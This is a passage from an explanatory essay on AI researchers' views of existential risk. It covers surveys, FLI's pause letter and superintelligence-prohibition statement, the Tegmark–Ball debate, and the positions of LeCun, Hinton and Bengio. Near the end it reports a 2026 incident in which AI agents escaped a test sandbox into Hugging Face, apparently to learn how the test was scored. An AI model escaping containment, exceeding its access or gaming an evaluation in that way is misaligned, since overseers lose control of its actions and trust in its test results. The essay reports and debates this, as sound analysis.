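They also didn't treat the problem as urgent. In 2016, AI Impacts showed respondents Russell's argument that a capable system with the wrong objective could be dangerous. About 70 percent called this at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 percent put it among the most important in the field. Only about 8 percent thought it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems, and 63 percent thought it was less valuable. In 2023, just over half called the problem at least very important, but respondents still didn't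 generally think it was more valuable to work on than others. This fits Alexander's view that the dispute was mostly about when to start working on the problem.

#### How much the wording matters

Small changes of wording produced very different forecasts. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every job, so the date for tasks (the third row of the table) shouldn't be earlier than the date for jobs (the fourth row). In 2023 it was 69 years earlier. In 2016, the median estimate of the chance that machines would master every task within 20 years was 10 percent. People who had first considered several particular occupations put the chance of automating all jobs in the same period at 0.01 percent.

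The answers about risk were steadier. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on the method that three of the four versions of the question in 2023 produced a median of 5 percent, and the fourth produced 10 percent. The fourth asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, which can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Different people answered the two questions, so they didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the result suggests that many didn't have a settled estimate. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2016 that the 5 percent might be "misuse of small probabilities or something." Many people may say 5 percent when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out."

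#### Who didn't answer

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. Dietterich, a prominent skeptic, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective," according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

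Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience at a Harvard event was asked a similar question before the event began, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. Researchers who answer a long survey about AI progress are surely much less self-selected than that audience, but nobody knows how much less.

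Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But only 15 percent of the researchers invited replied. The share among everyone invited could be as low as 6 to 8 percent, if none of the others would have given that high a chance, or over 90 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't tell what *most* researchers think without some assumption about those who didn't reply.

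Even the lower figure, 38 percent, amounts to roughly a thousand published AI researchers. That is more than enough to refute the claim that only the ignorant worry, even if the people who answered were not representative of the field.

### Newer surveys

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London thought AI Impacts had asked the wrong question, because it treated researchers as forecasters and left no room for other concerns. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They ran the survey in summer 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses, with a response rate of 7.6 percent. Only 3 percent of those who answered this question named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

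Karanam, a member of the team, summed this up in an article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The title goes too far, much as Etzioni did. Only 4 percent named privacy, but that doesn't mean the other 96 percent don't care about it. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which is close to Russell's concern. Karanam does concede that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story." The answers do show that few researchers think of extinction first when nobody prompts them.

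Other results from the same survey are better evidence for the skeptics. About 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. According to Tech Brew (2025), those who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Expecting very capable AI isn't the same as fearing it, so the 75 percent in Etzioni's poll can't count as worried.

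Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Their survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, suggests that it is a mistake to sort people into worried and unworried.

Severin Field's 2025 survey is much smaller, with 111 respondents from 1,090 invitations, most of them sent to authors at a leading machine learning conference. About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea behind Russell's example of the machine that calculates pi. The least concerned people also tended to know least about such ideas, which counts against the view that worry comes from ignorance. But the worry could have come before the knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about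 the subject.

The latest survey suggests that AI researchers' opinions have shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, about a third wanted slower progress and slightly more wanted faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, and researchers may want a slowdown for reasons other than extinction risk, such as concern about jobs. But this evidence makes it hard to say that most AI researchers are unworried today.

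### Does building AI make someone an expert on its effects?

Both sides have assumed that AI researchers are the people to ask. There is a good case for this, because researchers know how people train AI systems and how the systems fail, and they can tell real obstacles from fictional ones. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 what the public misunderstood about AI, many answered that people overestimated the technology or how close it was to general intelligence. Parts of the argument about risk are also technical, such as whether anyone can write down an objective that leaves out nothing important, and an outsider who gets these parts wrong will probably reach the wrong conclusion.

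But knowing how to build AI doesn't qualify someone to predict its effects, just as inventing a painkiller doesn't qualify a chemist to predict an epidemic of addiction. Those effects depend on what companies, governments and users do with AI, and researchers learn very little about that from training neural networks. O'Donovan and colleagues add that, according to the sociology of technology, the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. Many researchers also earn their living from AI, which could lead them to play down its dangers or exaggerate its power.

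Experts have forecast poorly even on AI's abilities, where they should have the greatest advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047. Walsh's experts had predicted 2061 for an easier standard, so the 2039 prediction from his sample of ordinary readers now looks more accurate. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI no more than about a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. An AI-aided proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026.

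The dates in the older surveys are now mainly of historical interest. Etzioni's Fellows were right that superintelligence wouldn't arrive within ten years. But Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027, which is early in the period that only six of the 80 Fellows chose.

A survey could instead ask people who study AI risk for a living. MIT Sloan describes a study of 272 international experts under the heading that catastrophic AI risks are "far above standard tolerability thresholds." But people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, so choosing them as the experts largely determines the result.

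Skill at building AI is therefore excellent evidence that a person isn't ignorant of AI, but much weaker evidence that their estimate of the probability of catastrophe is right. This applies both to Russell, who is alarmed, and to LeCun, who is not. If Hawking had the technical facts right, his lack of a background in AI also mattered less than Naam supposed.

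## Whether the word fits those who want to stop superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2015) reported on its website that even the researchers who took the risk seriously didn't want to "start trying to ban AI research." In December of that year, Russell and Tegmark wrote that the goal was not to slow AI research. Ten years later, FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Russell signed the call.

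### From safety research to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first asked for a slowdown in March 2023, when *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to halt for at least six months "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4," then OpenAI's newest model. FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would check that everyone followed them. FLI said it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general." The letter is dated March 22, but Kahn (2023) reported it in Fortune on March 29.

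Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, signed the letter. Mila, the research institute he founded, gives the date as March 29 in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He and Russell had also advised FLI on the text. Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed too. The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers and nobody from OpenAI among the early signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, still worked at Google and did not sign.

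The laboratories did not pause after the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for it. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that its other proposals, such as new regulators, would take longer than six months. It hoped the letter would build the political will for them.

Tegmark went further that October in *AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark 2023), a written statement to the US Senate. He divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, general-purpose systems that people can control, and uncontrollable systems, which he equated with superintelligence. He was in effect already proposing a prohibition when he recommended that the government refuse to license the development of uncontrollable systems until it was "absolutely certain" that it had adequate safeguards.

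The Future of Life Institute (FLI) adopted the demand two years later. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on October 22, 2025, although FLI's press release is now dated March 27, 2026.

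This time Hinton signed, along with Bengio and Russell. Signatories from outside the field ranged from Steve Bannon, the strategist and ally of Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They also included Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has since listed more than 134,000 signatures.

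FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition for lifting the prohibition but not the second, public support. The prohibition would stay in place if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe but the public still didn't want it.

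### Holding back one technology

Of the three accusations implied by "Luddite," ignorance is the hardest to make against these researchers, because Hinton and Bengio helped invent the technology they are worried about.

Many of the other signatories know far less. Prince Harry's signature is no evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, but his opinion counts as much as Hinton's on the second condition, which concerns what the public wants. FLI's American poll is better evidence of public opinion. In it, 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Tegmark overstated the evidence when he said that 95 percent of Americans oppose a race to superintelligence and that experts "want to ban it." In the poll, 5 percent supported the present unregulated development of advanced AI. The other 95 percent may include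 people who want some rules and also want to win the race, or who have no opinion. The list of signatories doesn't show what most experts think.

Tegmark answers the charge of Luddism by distinguishing AI tools from what he calls a new species. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he says most people want AI tools that cure cancer and prevent traffic accidents, but companies are instead trying to build something smarter than humans. He told the Senate that the current generation of AI could eventually provide nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of.

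He also argued there that regulation protects an industry. He wrote that better oversight might have prevented the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which the United States authorized no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. His opponents could use the same example, because by Tegmark's own account, public fear and costly new rules did much of the damage to nuclear power. Atkinson worried that talk of danger would bring the same to AI.

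Tegmark and Russell can now fairly be accused of wanting to slow AI down, since they openly want to hold back superintelligence. By ITIF's definition, everyone who supports the ban on human cloning is a Luddite too. Tegmark uses cloning as his example of a profitable technology that people decided to stop. The label is accurate in this sense, but it doesn't establish whether stopping the technology is a mistake.

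The signatories also resemble the historical Luddites, who objected to particular machines that threatened their work. In the statement's preamble, "human economic obsolescence" is the first danger listed, well before extinction. Some people now embrace the name, as the title of Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* (2026) suggests.

Tegmark's aim has clearly changed since 2015, but his reasoning may not have. He and Russell argued then that researchers should start early so that they would know how to control superintelligence by the time anyone could build it. He now believes we are closer to building it than to controlling it. If researchers won't know how to control it in time, the same reasoning supports waiting to build it until they do.

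### The debate with Dean Ball

In late 2025, Tegmark defended the statement against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has the transcript.

Ball first objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition might cover systems we would want. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and could write code and reason about law better than any person. He expected such a system by roughly 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily be dangerous. He thought that in practice legislators would end up allowing GPT-6 and banning GPT-7 because it sounded too frightening.

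Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or escaping human control, and require companies to show that their systems were unlikely to cause them. He noted that a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first show that the reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. Riskier AI systems would face stricter tests, just as opioids face stricter tests than cough medicine. A translation program would pass easily, but nobody could yet show that a superintelligence was unlikely to cause the listed harms.

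This mostly solves the problem of definition, but it requires a way to measure the risk. Engineers can calculate a reactor's failure rate because they understand its parts. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators check turbine blades and other components against technical standards rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash. General-purpose AI doesn't have such standards yet, and until it does, an approval requirement would work as a ban. Tegmark accepts that for superintelligence, but Ball feared that a regulator with so much power would stop useful systems as well. For example, industries threatened by AI could press it to reject any model that would put people out of work.

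Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never approved it for morning sickness, and most of the more than 10,000 children it is thought to have harmed were born in other countries. The true history supports his argument better than his version does, because a regulator that demanded evidence in advance prevented most of the harm in America. Ball complained that the FDA tests drugs for their average effect on large groups, which works badly for modern personalized treatments, and that people with a stake in the current system make it hard to change.

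Ball also argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that work, and it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. The statement doesn't address this difficulty. The prohibition may never end if it also covers the research needed to reach a scientific consensus. Researchers could study weaker systems instead, but what they learned might not apply to a superintelligence.

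The two men also disagreed about when to regulate. Ball wanted companies to release new technology, courts to deal with the harms, and governments to write standards based on experience. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for fire and cars, but said nobody would regulate hydrogen bombs that way, because even one mistake would be unacceptable. Ball admitted that lawsuits are a poor remedy for catastrophes, because the damages would exceed what any company owns.

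Ball is willing to change his mind about particular dangers. He opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 but supported a narrower one a year later, because OpenAI's o1 model had shown reasoning skills that he thought made biological and cyber attacks more likely. He said he hadn't seen comparable evidence for the risk of extinction. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable if dangerous systems show warning signs first, but not if the first clear sign is a system that nobody can stop.

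When the host asked Ball for the probability of doom, he said 0.01 percent, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. If a life is valued at $10 million, as in Jones's calculation, removing even that risk would be worth $1,000 to each person. That would pay for a lot of safety research, but so small a risk probably wouldn't justify going without major medical advances for the 20 years that Tegmark was prepared to wait. Waiting is easy to justify at Tegmark's much higher estimate of the danger.

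### Moral panic and self-interest

People who run AI companies were publicly worried about AI risk well before this debate. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio also signed, as did Hinton, who had just left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers.

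The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on June 6, 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*). Andreessen (2023) conceded that some believers in "killer AI" were "actual innovators of the technology," but he called the alarm a moral panic, an irrational social contagion of the kind that every important new technology sets off. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarized his view as the belief that with every new technology "the Luddites come out of the woodwork."

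Andreessen divided people alarmed about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers," after the two groups that supported the American prohibition of alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was harmful, and the bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. In AI, he said, the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from startups and open-source competitors. He also suspected the motives of some Baptists, saying that scientists who warn about their own inventions may be boasting about how important those inventions are, and that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers."

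On the danger itself, Andreessen argued that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals of its own, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Like Etzioni's objection in 2015, this misses Russell's worry, which doesn't require a machine to be alive. Andreessen also asked what observation would prove the worriers wrong, which is a fair question for anyone who predicts a catastrophe without a date.

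The writer Alan Jacobs annotated the essay and found other problems. Andreessen promised children an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, then insisted that AI was only code. Andreessen also based his claim about moral panics on an archive of mistaken fears about technology, and Jacobs asked where it recorded the fears that proved correct. An archive of only false alarms will make any new alarm look false, which is another case of selection bias.

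Critics on the left make a different version of the argument from self-interest. They call alarm about AI "criti-hype," because a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) describes this view and rejects it, partly because some of the warnings come from whistleblowers.

Both versions are plausible for chief executives. Signing one sentence about extinction had no downside for them, and it may have helped to attract investors or friendly regulation. They have less reason to support the Statement on Superintelligence, which would prohibit what several of them are trying to build, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are not among the prominent signatories FLI names. However, *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) says that by September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk were backing calls to slow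 AI down, "perhaps for self-serving reasons," and adds that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

Profit is a much worse explanation for the warnings of Bengio and Russell, who are professors, or of Hinton, who gave up a job at Google. Academics do receive grants and attention for studying risks, but these three were already famous, and Russell began warning about superintelligence when doing so was more likely to bring ridicule than money. The skeptics have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, and LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, is trying to build a different kind of AI from the one his opponents fear. A person's motives are a reason to check their claims, but not evidence enough to show that the claims are false.

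### Where the leading researchers stand now

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio want to prohibit superintelligence for now, while LeCun thinks the danger is imaginary.

Bengio warned of "huge dangers" in November 2026 (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). When he signed FLI's statement, he said that researchers must first learn to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people." Russell warned in February 2026 that technology companies were gambling with the future of the human species, according to Bove (2026) in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. The campaign for a prohibition continued in September, when Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments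 not to wait for "another warning shot."

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun told Fortune in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, and that he called Amodei "deluded." In 2015 he had thought that even an unlikely AI uprising deserved some precautions. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports the reasons he gave in Seoul later in October 2026. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, and that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough to control anyone. He expects AI to improve gradually in many areas, so he thinks a system able to dominate humanity couldn't appear suddenly. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But jets are safe partly because regulators certify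 them before they carry passengers, and Tegmark wants governments to treat AI the same way.

The computer scientist Cal Newport agrees with LeCun that superintelligence isn't close. He wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) in response to several Anthropic employees who had said that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He argued that nobody knows how to build such a machine, and that companies avoid the problem by assuming their models will solve it.

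The two sides interpret the same evidence differently, as an incident in July 2026 shows. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Constantin's *'I think he's completely deluded'* (2026), LeCun blames recent cases of rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain AI during tests. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) reports that Tegmark sees the agents' cooperation and conflict as a sign that superintelligent AI would be a new species.

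LeCun may be right about how the agents got out, but his account doesn't explain why they tried. Russell's argument about instrumental goals does, since information about the scoring would help with almost any task in the test. Better sandboxes might still be enough for today's systems, and the incident doesn't show that anyone is close to building a superintelligence.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take neither side in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would produce superintelligence, partly because AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They expect how fast people and organizations change to matter more than how fast the technology does, so they want to reform institutions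 and make society more resilient. Their approach would help with many dangers whether or not superintelligence arrives, but it would be least useful in the case Tegmark fears most, where a system improves itself faster than any institution can respond.
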